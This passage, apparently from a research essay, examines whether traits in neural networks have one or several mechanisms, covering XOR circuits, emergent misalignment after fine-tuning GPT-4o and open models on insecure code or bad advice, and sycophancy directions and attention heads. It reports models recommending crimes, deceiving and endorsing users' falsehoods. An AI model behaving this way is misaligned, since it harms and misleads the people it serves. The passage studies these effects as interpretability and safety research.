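| The algorithm | both of the algorithms they tested matched perfectly |
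| The algorithm's place in the network | 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the count left out many of the larger circuits. None of the trained networks had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

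### Several mechanisms or several descriptions

The 85 circuits in the first network should not be counted as 85 bases for XOR. The network has six hidden neurons in two layers of three, and every circuit needs at least one neuron from each layer, so at most three circuits could have no hidden neurons in common. Many of the 85 may also be smaller circuits with harmless extra connections. The 1982 requirement that a basis have no redundant parts would exclude these circuits, just as it excludes the food colouring in the vial.

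The interpretations are even less like separate mechanisms, because hundreds of them can apply to the same neurons and weights. Méloux and colleagues list 24 for one circuit in another of their XOR networks, and two of these differ only in how they label the last neuron. One earlier neuron computes whether the inputs are equal, and another computes whether at least one of them is 0. The last neuron computes "not equal" in one interpretation and "not equal, and at least one input is 0" in the other.

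These interpretations would disagree only if the inputs were unequal and neither was 0, which is impossible when both inputs are 0 or 1. Both labels therefore fit everything the network does in ordinary use. An experimenter could force the two earlier neurons into the impossible combination and see how the last one responds, but that would show what the neuron does in a state the network never otherwise reaches. Both labels would still describe a single mechanism.

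Two circuits that pass through different neurons are harder to classify. They are good candidates for two bases if each works when the other is disabled and both are active in the intact network. The circuit test doesn't establish that both conditions hold. It shows that a subnetwork can compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, and a backup circuit that is inactive in the intact network would also pass.

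Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. In biology, one researcher may study how organs interact and another how molecules interact within a cell, and both can be right. In their view, the best way to divide up a network depends on what we want to explain, predict or control.

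This accounts for only some of the apparent rivalry between circuits. Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of detail the same and still found conflicting explanations. A claim that particular neurons carry out an algorithm in the intact network can also be false, even if it is useful to describe them that way.

Two studies reach different conclusions about larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, keeping the task the same but varying the inputs. It found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. The paper calls this phantom specialisation, because the circuits only appear specialised for different inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis choices that a researcher could reasonably make, and found circuits that were not interchangeable.

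The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Neither is good evidence of plural realisation. Interchangeable circuits may be overlapping samples of one mechanism. If the circuits aren't interchangeable, they can't all be complete explanations of the same behaviour, and some may be wrong.

The number of alternatives also seems to depend on how sure a model is. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families, using questions in ordinary language. Alternative groups were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. One possible reason is that when two answers have nearly equal scores, any one of many small contributions is enough to decide between them. Each such contribution would be a whole basis for the answer only when the decision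 is close.

### Stricter tests for circuits

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that explanations are not unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. This is reasonable for many purposes but risky for someone trying to remove a trait, because a circuit that predicts the trait perfectly may be only one of two mechanisms that produce it.

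The researchers doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different account. They find it more promising to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. For a suspected second basis, this would mean showing what the rest of the network does while the first circuit is working.

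*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a task's circuit should also be consistent across inputs and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, were consistent but overlapped heavily across tasks, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but changed with the input. The number of mechanisms a researcher finds may therefore depend on the size of the components.

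*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the related problem that a circuit can change substantially when researchers replace their examples with equivalent ones. Its stability guarantees are useful, but in principle they could hide plural realisation. If one set of examples led the search to one mechanism and another set led it to a second, keeping only what the two results had in common might discard both.

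Agreement between several methods is better evidence than a high score on one, as long as the methods don't share a weakness. Five searches that disrupt one connection at a time could find the same circuit and miss the same parallel path. Agreement between a search that disrupts connections and one that restores them would be more convincing.

### Evidence for two bases at once

Anyone claiming plural realisation should first show that both mechanisms are active in the unaltered network on the same inputs. This excludes backups that start only after an ablation. It also excludes pathways that normally do nothing but that an intervention may activate, which Méloux and colleagues call dormant pathways when describing an earlier dispute. Steering may also activate such pathways.

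The behaviour should also continue when researchers disable either of the two mechanisms alone, and stop when they disable both. Researchers need to check that any recovery comes from the other mechanism and not from rescaling or weaker opposition.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified circuits for the concept of animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. It then removed each circuit and repeated the search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing that could replace the removed circuit, which suggests that none of the models had a second compact circuit. The paper notes that a backup could still be spread over many more connections or appear only with different data.

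Finally, it should be possible to mask each mechanism separately, as with the two poisons in Jones and Smith. An unusual prompt is the best kind of mask because it doesn't change the network. Wang and colleagues interfered with the detection of the repeated name by inserting a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occurred twice before the blank. GPT-2 small gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23 percent of such cases, compared with 0.7 percent normally. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Even with the extra mention of Mary, the model gave "Mary" the higher probability most of the time, so either it has another way of finding the answer or the mask is only partly effective.

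Two signals in the same model are a better candidate for two bases than the backup heads. The heads that turn the name movers away from "John" send them one signal about which name to avoid and another about its position in the sentence. Both signals are present in the intact model, and the researchers altered them separately. The right name led by 3.55 points with both signals intact, and still led by 2.45 with a random name signal and the correct position signal.

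They did not try a random position signal, but they found that the lead was approximately

2.31*p* + 0.99*n*,

where *p* is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and *n* is 1 for a correct name signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. If the formula also holds when *p* is 0, the name signal alone would give a lead of about 1 point.

Either signal alone may therefore be enough to put the right name ahead on average, though not by the usual margin. Both signals also rely on the same name movers. To complete the case, researchers would need to measure the name signal by itself, and find one prompt that blocks only that signal and another that blocks only the position signal.

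## Emergent misalignment: one trait in differently trained models

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

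Training on bad advice has the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The trigger in these cases is an ordinary question, and the manifestation is a harmful answer. Models that began with the same weights seem to have acquired the same trait from different data, so we can ask whether the trait has the same basis in each model. This question is about multiple realisation, and answering it would not show that any one model has several bases for the trait.

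Fine-tuned versions of one model mostly keep its coordinates, so researchers can compare them direction by direction and head by head. Networks trained separately from scratch have no common coordinates, so a direction in one does not correspond to the same list of numbers in another. Fine-tuned versions also inherit the original model's mechanisms, so we should expect them to have more in common than unrelated models would.

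### Bad advice and similar directions

Much of the evidence comes from three datasets that Edward Turner and colleagues released in 2025: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Anna Soligo, Turner and two other researchers then looked for a direction behind the misalignment. They averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers:

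*v* = mean(*h* for misaligned answers) − mean(*h* for aligned answers).

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that models trained on different datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Wang and colleagues report causal tests in which steering an aligned model along the direction made it misaligned, and ablating the direction from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. If a direction taken from one model suppresses misalignment in another, the two models' mechanisms probably share at least one stage.

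Nadaf found a similar convergence in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model. The shifts that fine-tuning caused in their activations had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for shifts caused by random changes to the weights.

Nadaf also argues that the model had the relevant structure before fine-tuning. He gave the original model the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code, and found a set of four directions for each. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

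Removing the corresponding directions from the activations throughout a new fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the corresponding directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But the model trained without these directions also gave no bad advice on the training subject, so the intervention may simply have stopped it from learning to give bad advice.

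Finding a shared direction also doesn't show which weights produce it. In another run, Nadaf prevented the trained weights from changing in ways that would write along the same directions. The model still became misaligned, at a rate of 26.6 percent versus 26.7 percent without the restriction. Presumably, training had changed the inputs to other weights that could already write along those directions.

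### The same attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on Turner's three datasets and computed a misalignment direction in each fine-tuned model at layer 23 of 36. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards that direction.

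Of the 368 heads Haseeb and Tahir tested, three were among the top five in all three models. If each model's top five had been drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been less than 1 in 1,000. This comparison somewhat overstates how surprising the overlap is, because some heads may affect layer 23 more than others regardless of the training data, and because Haseeb and Tahir computed all three directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, which the medical model had written.

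They next had each model answer nine new questions, 16 times each, while replacing the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
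| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, especially in the finance and sports models. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They measured how much this restored the recipient's preference for misaligned answers, compared with inserting the original model's outputs. On average, the transplanted outputs had between 59 and 119 percent of the effect of the recipient's own outputs, so the heads seem to function similarly in all three models.

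These heads are still at most a partial basis for the trait, because each model gave some misaligned answers without its top five heads. The heads may also pass on differences that arose in earlier layers. In that case, two models could acquire the trait through different weight changes and still use the same heads to express it.

### Insecure code and a different direction

The similarities described so far were all between models trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues compared a wider range of training data in two models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Besides insecure code, they used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also causes emergent misalignment. They rewrote some datasets as code without changing the content, so a statement about music became a small function that returned it.

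| Starting model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

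They then tried ablation on the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time before ablation. Ablating its own misalignment direction reduced this rate to 1.30 percent. Ablating the direction from the insecure-code model instead increased the rate to 15.28 percent.

This is strong evidence against the simplest shared-basis view, that one direction carries misalignment in every model. It doesn't rule out a shared component, because a difference between two averages mixes everything that distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones.

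Suppose *p* and *q* are perpendicular unit vectors, where *p* is a direction for harmfulness and *q* is a direction for conversational prose as opposed to code. The medical model's misaligned answers might be more harmful and more conversational than its aligned ones, which would give the direction *p* + *q*. The code model's misaligned answers might be more harmful but more like code, which would give *p* − *q*. These two directions have a cosine similarity of zero, although both contain *p*.

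Ablating *p* − *q* could even make the medical model worse. If its activations on some question measured 1 along *p* and 5 along *q*, the ablation would remove the difference between the two and leave 3 along each, tripling the harmful component along *p*.

I don't know whether this happened in Olmo. The ablation might instead have damaged something that normally keeps the model's answers harmless. Ablating random directions would help show how easily that happens. A better test of a shared basis would first separate harmfulness from format, perhaps by comparing harmful and harmless answers written in the same style, and then ablate only the harmfulness direction in both models.

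Experiments on GPT-4o provide some evidence of a common component. Wang and colleagues used a second network to break GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, then picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose enough in every misaligned model they examined, including those trained on insecure code, to distinguish them all from the aligned models.

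The other features depended more on the training data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. This suggests that, at least in GPT-4o, the trait's causal basis has a part common to all the models and several parts that vary with the training data.

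Li and colleagues think that describing emergent misalignment as a general evil persona is misleading. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations. The closer the question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, but only −0.08 for models that were merely instructed to be evil.

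The correlations behind that average vary a lot. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the instructed model and −0.65 for the model fine-tuned on insecure code, so there is almost no contrast. The dependence on distance is also compatible with a shared mechanism that some questions trigger more strongly than others.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the training data matters. They found that fine-tuning the same model on different datasets changed its scores on individual questions in different ways, which would not happen if the starting model alone determined the result.

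### Format, length and other differences between studies

Data format explains much of the disagreement about directions. The similar directions and shared heads came from datasets in which a user asks for advice, while Li and colleagues found the lowest similarities when they compared such datasets with code. In their experiments, code versions also produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average than advice versions with the same content.

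Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found another effect of format in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Fine-tuning models on human-written web documents about villains, domination and harmful behaviour did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on synthetic questions and answers based on the same documents did.

A weak effect can also make a direction unreliable. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, only 1.8 to 5.2 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on the educational version of the code gave 4.5 to 8.0 percent, which reverses the original finding. A direction computed from only a few misaligned answers may mostly reflect accidental features of those answers.

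Mixing in other data can almost eliminate the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models, each fine-tuned on equal amounts of ordinary conversation and one of Turner's three advice datasets. Only Qwen3-8B with financial advice became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18 percent. The training method might also matter. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares training all of a model's weights with the more common practice of training a small set of added weights, which takes less compute.

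In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust emergent misalignment is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as others had found. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign it. The second round of risky advice had little effect, so the model appeared to have become resistant.

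But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made them similar in length, the apparently rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. Earlier work had linked sudden changes in the weights to the onset of misalignment, but the researchers found that these changes did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

Rao and colleagues reproduced the initial effect, so these results cast more doubt on claims about reversing misalignment than on its existence. But if the length of the training answers affects how often a model misbehaves, a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers may partly represent length rather than misalignment.

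### One trait or eight

The shared-basis question assumes that the fine-tuned models have the same trait. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested this assumption with a benchmark called EMERGE, which scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately:

- abusive content
- anti-human sentiment
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
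- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination (stating false information as fact)
- sycophancy

They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, giving 104 combinations. For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared its rate before fine-tuning, *r*, with its rate afterwards, *r*′, on questions from outside the subject of the training data. The size of the shift was

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*).

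A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now misbehaves at every opportunity.

Betley's eight questions indicated the overall amount of misalignment well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between the rate on those questions and the average shift, but were less informative about its kind. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one misbehaviour was typically 0.28, four times what the researchers would expect from their choice of test items alone. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions but shifted by 0.18 in discrimination. Models trained on wrong answers in mathematics also had a rate of zero but shifted by 0.31 in deception.

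Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Deception was already common before fine-tuning, with rates between 46 and 70 percent. From a starting rate of 60 percent, a shift of 0.31 means an increase to about 72 percent. Many of the pairs with identical rates probably had rates of zero, where the eight questions failed to detect anything. The pairs also include different starting models, and the average shift varied greatly between them. It was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the training method could not reach some parts of that model.

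Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat every emergently misaligned model as having the same trait. If one model mainly deceives people and another mainly encourages violence, it isn't surprising that they have different causal bases. But the eight kinds of misbehaviour tend to increase together. The misalignment rate on Betley's questions accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the models' profiles, which would be strange if the eight were unrelated.

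The features in GPT-4o suggest that different misbehaviours could have partly separate causes. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature, the model recommended more illegal acts but made no more factual errors. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. To compare models trained on different data more cleanly, researchers could therefore study one misbehaviour at a time, for example by testing whether the medical and code models deceive people through the same mechanism.

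### Two mechanisms in one fine-tuned model

No published study seems to have shown that one fine-tuned model has two mechanisms for misalignment, each sufficient without the other. The ten features in GPT-4o are probably the closest example, because several can be active in the same misaligned model. Wang and colleagues caused misalignment in the original model by strengthening any of the ten, and reduced it in the fine-tuned models by steering against any of them.

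Neither result shows that a feature is a whole basis. Strengthening a feature from outside may produce behaviour that the model would not produce by itself. Researchers reduced misalignment by steering against one feature and leaving the others alone, but this does not show that the others were insufficient. This kind of steering can push activations well past zero, and the ten features have somewhat similar directions, so steering against one may have counteracted several. Resetting one feature at a time to its level before fine-tuning would be more informative.

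Wang and colleagues also report that Soligo's group fine-tuned a model by adding several very small sets of weights, and that different sets seemed to specialise in different kinds of misalignment. If so, the sets are more likely to be bases of different dispositions, or parts of one shared basis, than separate, complete bases for the same behaviour.

Nadaf found that removing the persona directions from an already misaligned model eliminated only 36 percent of its misalignment, with an uncertainty range of 17 to 52 percent. The rest might have come from another mechanism, or the intervention might have been too weak. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities.

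A model trained on two kinds of harmful data would be a better place to look. Nadaf trained one on a mixture of bad code and bad financial advice, and 41 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Researchers could find the mechanism that each kind of data produces when used alone and check whether both are active in the mixed model. They could then disable the two mechanisms on the same questions, first one at a time and then together. The interventions would have to avoid disturbing format and style, because Li and colleagues found that ablating a direction taken from another model can increase the behaviour the ablation was meant to suppress.

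## Sycophancy: several mechanisms in the same weights?

Most studies of sycophancy look for mechanisms inside one trained model, so they come closer to testing plural realisation than comparisons between fine-tuned models do. Some test whether different sycophantic behaviours, such as flattering a user and endorsing the user's mistakes, have different causal bases. Plural realisation would instead require two bases for the same behaviour, such as endorsing mistakes.

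These questions are easy to confuse because researchers use the word "sycophancy" for many things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) surveys experts, draws up a taxonomy and calls sycophancy a fragmented construct. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds that earlier research distinguished: sycophantic feedback, giving in when a user asks "are you sure?", adopting an answer the user suggested, and repeating a user's mistakes.

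### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared agreement with praise. In their main example, a user says what 18 − 12 is and asks whether the model has the same answer. They distinguished three behaviours:

- Sycophantic agreement: the user says 5, and the model says 5 too.
- Genuine agreement: the user says 6, and so does the model.
- Sycophantic praise: the model praises the user excessively, for instance by writing "You are brilliant", whether or not the user is right.

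One reply can contain both praise and agreement. To exclude agreement that came from ignorance, the researchers kept only questions the model could reliably answer when nobody suggested an answer. They also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that calling them brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 would clearly be excessive.

The researchers wrote replies of each kind, ran the model on them, and recorded its activations at the end of each reply. They computed a direction for each behaviour in the same way as the misalignment directions, by subtracting the average activation for replies without the behaviour from the average for replies with it.

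They did this for arithmetic and for eight sets of factual statements, then found the main direction the nine results shared. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

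Next, the researchers steered three of the models along each direction and measured all three behaviours. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points. The side effect is the change in whichever of the other two behaviours changed more.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Intended change | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
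| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering was mostly selective. The main exception was praise in Llama, where the side effect was larger than the intended effect of steering either kind of agreement. The researchers measured praise artificially, by making the model finish a sentence that began "you are" and classifying the adjective. This shows that the direction makes the adjective more flattering, but it is weaker evidence of how often the model would flatter someone unprompted.

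Even so, these results make it unlikely that agreement and praise depend on a single sycophancy direction. Earlier researchers had steered sycophancy with just one direction, but Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a direction computed from mixed examples can overlap with several more specific ones. Early research on refusal, the disposition to decline harmful requests, also attributed it to one direction, while later research attributed it to several independent ones.

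### One agreement signal or two

Sycophantic and genuine agreement look alike from the outside, since the model repeats what the user said in both cases. Two separate mechanisms for agreeing could explain why their directions are nearly perpendicular, but so could a single agreement signal if the model also represents whether a reply is true.

Suppose the activations contain a vector *a* when the reply agrees with the user and −*a* when it disagrees, plus a vector *t* when the reply is true and −*t* when it is false. Sycophantic agreement then gives *a* − *t*, and genuine agreement gives *a* + *t*. If all four combinations are equally common, the differences between averages are proportional to these two vectors. If *a* and *t* are also perpendicular, the cosine similarity of the two directions is

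(|*a*|² − |*t*|²)/(|*a*|² + |*t*|²).

This is 0.99 when *t* is 7 percent as long as *a*, and 0.07 when *t* is 93 percent as long. So the fall from 0.99 to 0.07 could mean that later layers represent truth more strongly, while both kinds of agreement still use the same signal *a*.

The selective steering could arise in the same way. Adding *a* − *t* would push the model towards agreeing and towards saying something false. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 5, both pushes make 5 more likely. If the user says 6, the push towards agreeing makes 6 more likely and the push towards falsehood makes it less likely, so the two might cancel. Sycophantic agreement would then increase while genuine agreement stayed about the same, as Vennemeyer and colleagues found.

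They also removed the directions for one behaviour and could still detect or steer the others. That doesn't rule out a common signal either, because removing *a* + *t* leaves a perpendicular *a* − *t* untouched. A more direct test would be to ablate *a* alone and see whether both kinds of agreement decline. The researchers say the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty is still an open question.

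Another limitation is that the unsteered model almost never agreed with false claims in the main experiment, because the researchers had selected questions it knew well. Steering produced sycophancy where there had been almost none. As with the cup that a demon would shatter, this result doesn't show that the model has a basis for the behaviour in ordinary use.

A harder set of questions, including one in which the user suspects that there is a secret military base under Denver's airport, is more informative. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8 percent of its replies to these questions. Steering against sycophantic agreement reduced this to 45.3 percent and changed genuine agreement by only 0.2 points. The direction therefore seems to have some selective influence on the model's existing sycophancy, but about nine tenths of it remained. Stronger steering,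 or steering at several layers, might have removed more.

The effect was less selective in longer conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for steering towards genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, increasing it by 0.14 and 0.10.

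### Separable activations and separate mechanisms

A calculator stores different digits when it adds 2 and 3 than when it adds 40 and 50, so someone reading its memory could always tell which sum it was doing, even though the same circuit does both. A network's activations can likewise differ because one mechanism has received different inputs.

Researchers often look for such differences with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. According to *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), high accuracy shows that a component's activations contain information that predicts sycophancy. It does not by itself show that the component causes sycophancy. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, note that one of the directions that the earlier paper found by probing was not very effective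 for steering.

Baez and colleagues used probing and steering to compare two kinds of sycophancy. In the factual kind, a model corrects a user's false claim but gives in when the user objects. In the opinion kind, it starts neutral and then adopts the user's opinion. They measured how well a probe trained on one kind could recognise the other, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

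| Measurement | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on factual cases, tested on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Probe trained on opinion cases, tested on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, the opinion direction and the factual direction each steered both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual direction changed it by 19. Two behaviours may therefore have similar representations in one model and different ones in another, so a result from one model is weak evidence about sycophancy in general.

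The distinction also helped reduce sycophancy. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama along one combined direction, the lowest rates they achieved without spoiling too many replies were 11 percent for factual sycophancy and 14 percent for opinion sycophancy. Steering along two separate directions, each with its own strength, lowered these to 9 and 7 percent. Two adjustable directions therefore worked better than one, but the mechanisms behind the two kinds of sycophancy could still share many parts. Baez and colleagues also acknowledge that irrelevant differences between their datasets may have affected the directions.

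### A suggested answer and a bare challenge

Chen and colleagues looked for individual attention heads instead of directions. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. For instance, the model might switch from helium to hydrogen after the user says the answer is hydrogen.

To trace the user's influence, they inserted activations from a run without the user's suggestion into the run with it and checked whether this restored the right answer. For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter without adding anyone's opinion.

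In the comparison, inserting activations at the end of the prompt had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to select its answer. With the user's suggestion, inserting them had an effect from about layer 12. The suggestion therefore reaches the end of the prompt before the model selects an answer, and then biases the selection.

A few early attention heads carry most of this influence in Llama. The experiment used only questions that the model had answered sycophantically, and replacing the outputs of four heads reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 percent. Most of the early heads that carry a suggestion already did so before Llama's instruction training, though this training more than doubled their average effect. The mechanism was spread across more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

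The researchers then varied how the user made the suggestion. They tried questions without lettered options, an objection after the model had already answered, and descriptions such as "the lightest and most abundant element" in place of "hydrogen". Each time, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same as in the original experiment. This is good evidence that these prompts trigger the same mechanism.

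A user can also challenge an answer without suggesting another, by writing "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the top ten heads were the same as in the original experiment, and the correlation between the heads' effects in the two experiments was 0.27, compared with 0.73 to 0.86 for the other variations. Several heads that mattered only for the bare challenge carried information about the model's original, correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This is plausible, but finding the answer in a head's output doesn't show that the head suppresses it.

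This is probably the best evidence so far that one sycophantic behaviour, abandoning a correct answer, can have partly different mechanisms in the same weights. But the triggers differ, and so does the model's task, because it can adopt an answer the user suggests but has to find another one itself when the user only challenges its answer. Both cases may also use the same later heads to retrieve an answer.

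One prompt contained both kinds of pressure: "I don't think that's right. I believe the answer is (B)." Some of the heads for the bare challenge worked slightly against changing the answer here, although they should have helped to change it if the two mechanisms operated side by side. Chen and colleagues therefore seem to have found mechanisms that depend on what the user says, rather than two that produce the same answer together.

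Gemma-2-9B gave in to a bare challenge on only 0.8 percent of questions, which left 12 examples, too few to repeat the comparison.

### Three reasons for agreeing

People may agree with someone out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether a language model has corresponding modes of sycophancy. They used 948 situations with some pressure to agree. In one, a manager presents misleading quarterly results as accurate and asks an employee to approve them.

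Gemma-2-9B responded to each situation several times, each time with a different description of the character it should play. One character valued harmony and emotional connection, another used charm to gain social standing, and a third feared a backlash. A balanced, honest character served as a comparison. The researchers stress that they are not claiming the model feels warmth or fear.

The three characters scored 0.91, 0.94 and 0.87 on a sycophancy scale from 0 to 1, while the balanced one scored 0.35. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, identified the character from a reply only 57.8 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time, since there were five characters to choose from, including one instructed to resist sycophancy. A probe on Gemma's activations at the end of the prompt identified the mode perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

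The three modes appear to produce nearly the same behaviour through clearly different internal processes, but the comparison favours the activations because the probe learned from about 3,000 labelled examples, while the judge had only a prompt. A text classifier trained on as many labelled replies might have done much better than the judge. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had almost the same overall accuracy as the first but recognised the conflict-avoiding character 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for the first, so the replies contained some information that the first judge missed.

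The modes also differed in how they agreed. On the judge's flattery scale, the approval-seeking character scored 0.82 and the conflict-avoiding one 0.52. The modes have the same manifestation if we describe it simply as agreeing, but not if we include the manner of agreement.

### What the character descriptions explain

The modes separated perfectly because every prompt for a given mode contained the same description of a character, and a language model's activations at the end of a prompt reflect the earlier text. To identify the mode, a probe only had to detect which of a few fixed texts was in the prompt. Three descriptions of people who liked different foods would probably have been just as easy to separate.

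Jain and colleagues subtracted the activations for the balanced character in the same situation, which removed the effect of the situation but not that of the description. They also tested the probe on new situations, but with the same descriptions. Rewording each description in many ways and testing the probe on unfamiliar wordings would have been stricter. Even passing that test would show only that the activations represent the kind of character, which a model has to represent somehow to play the part.

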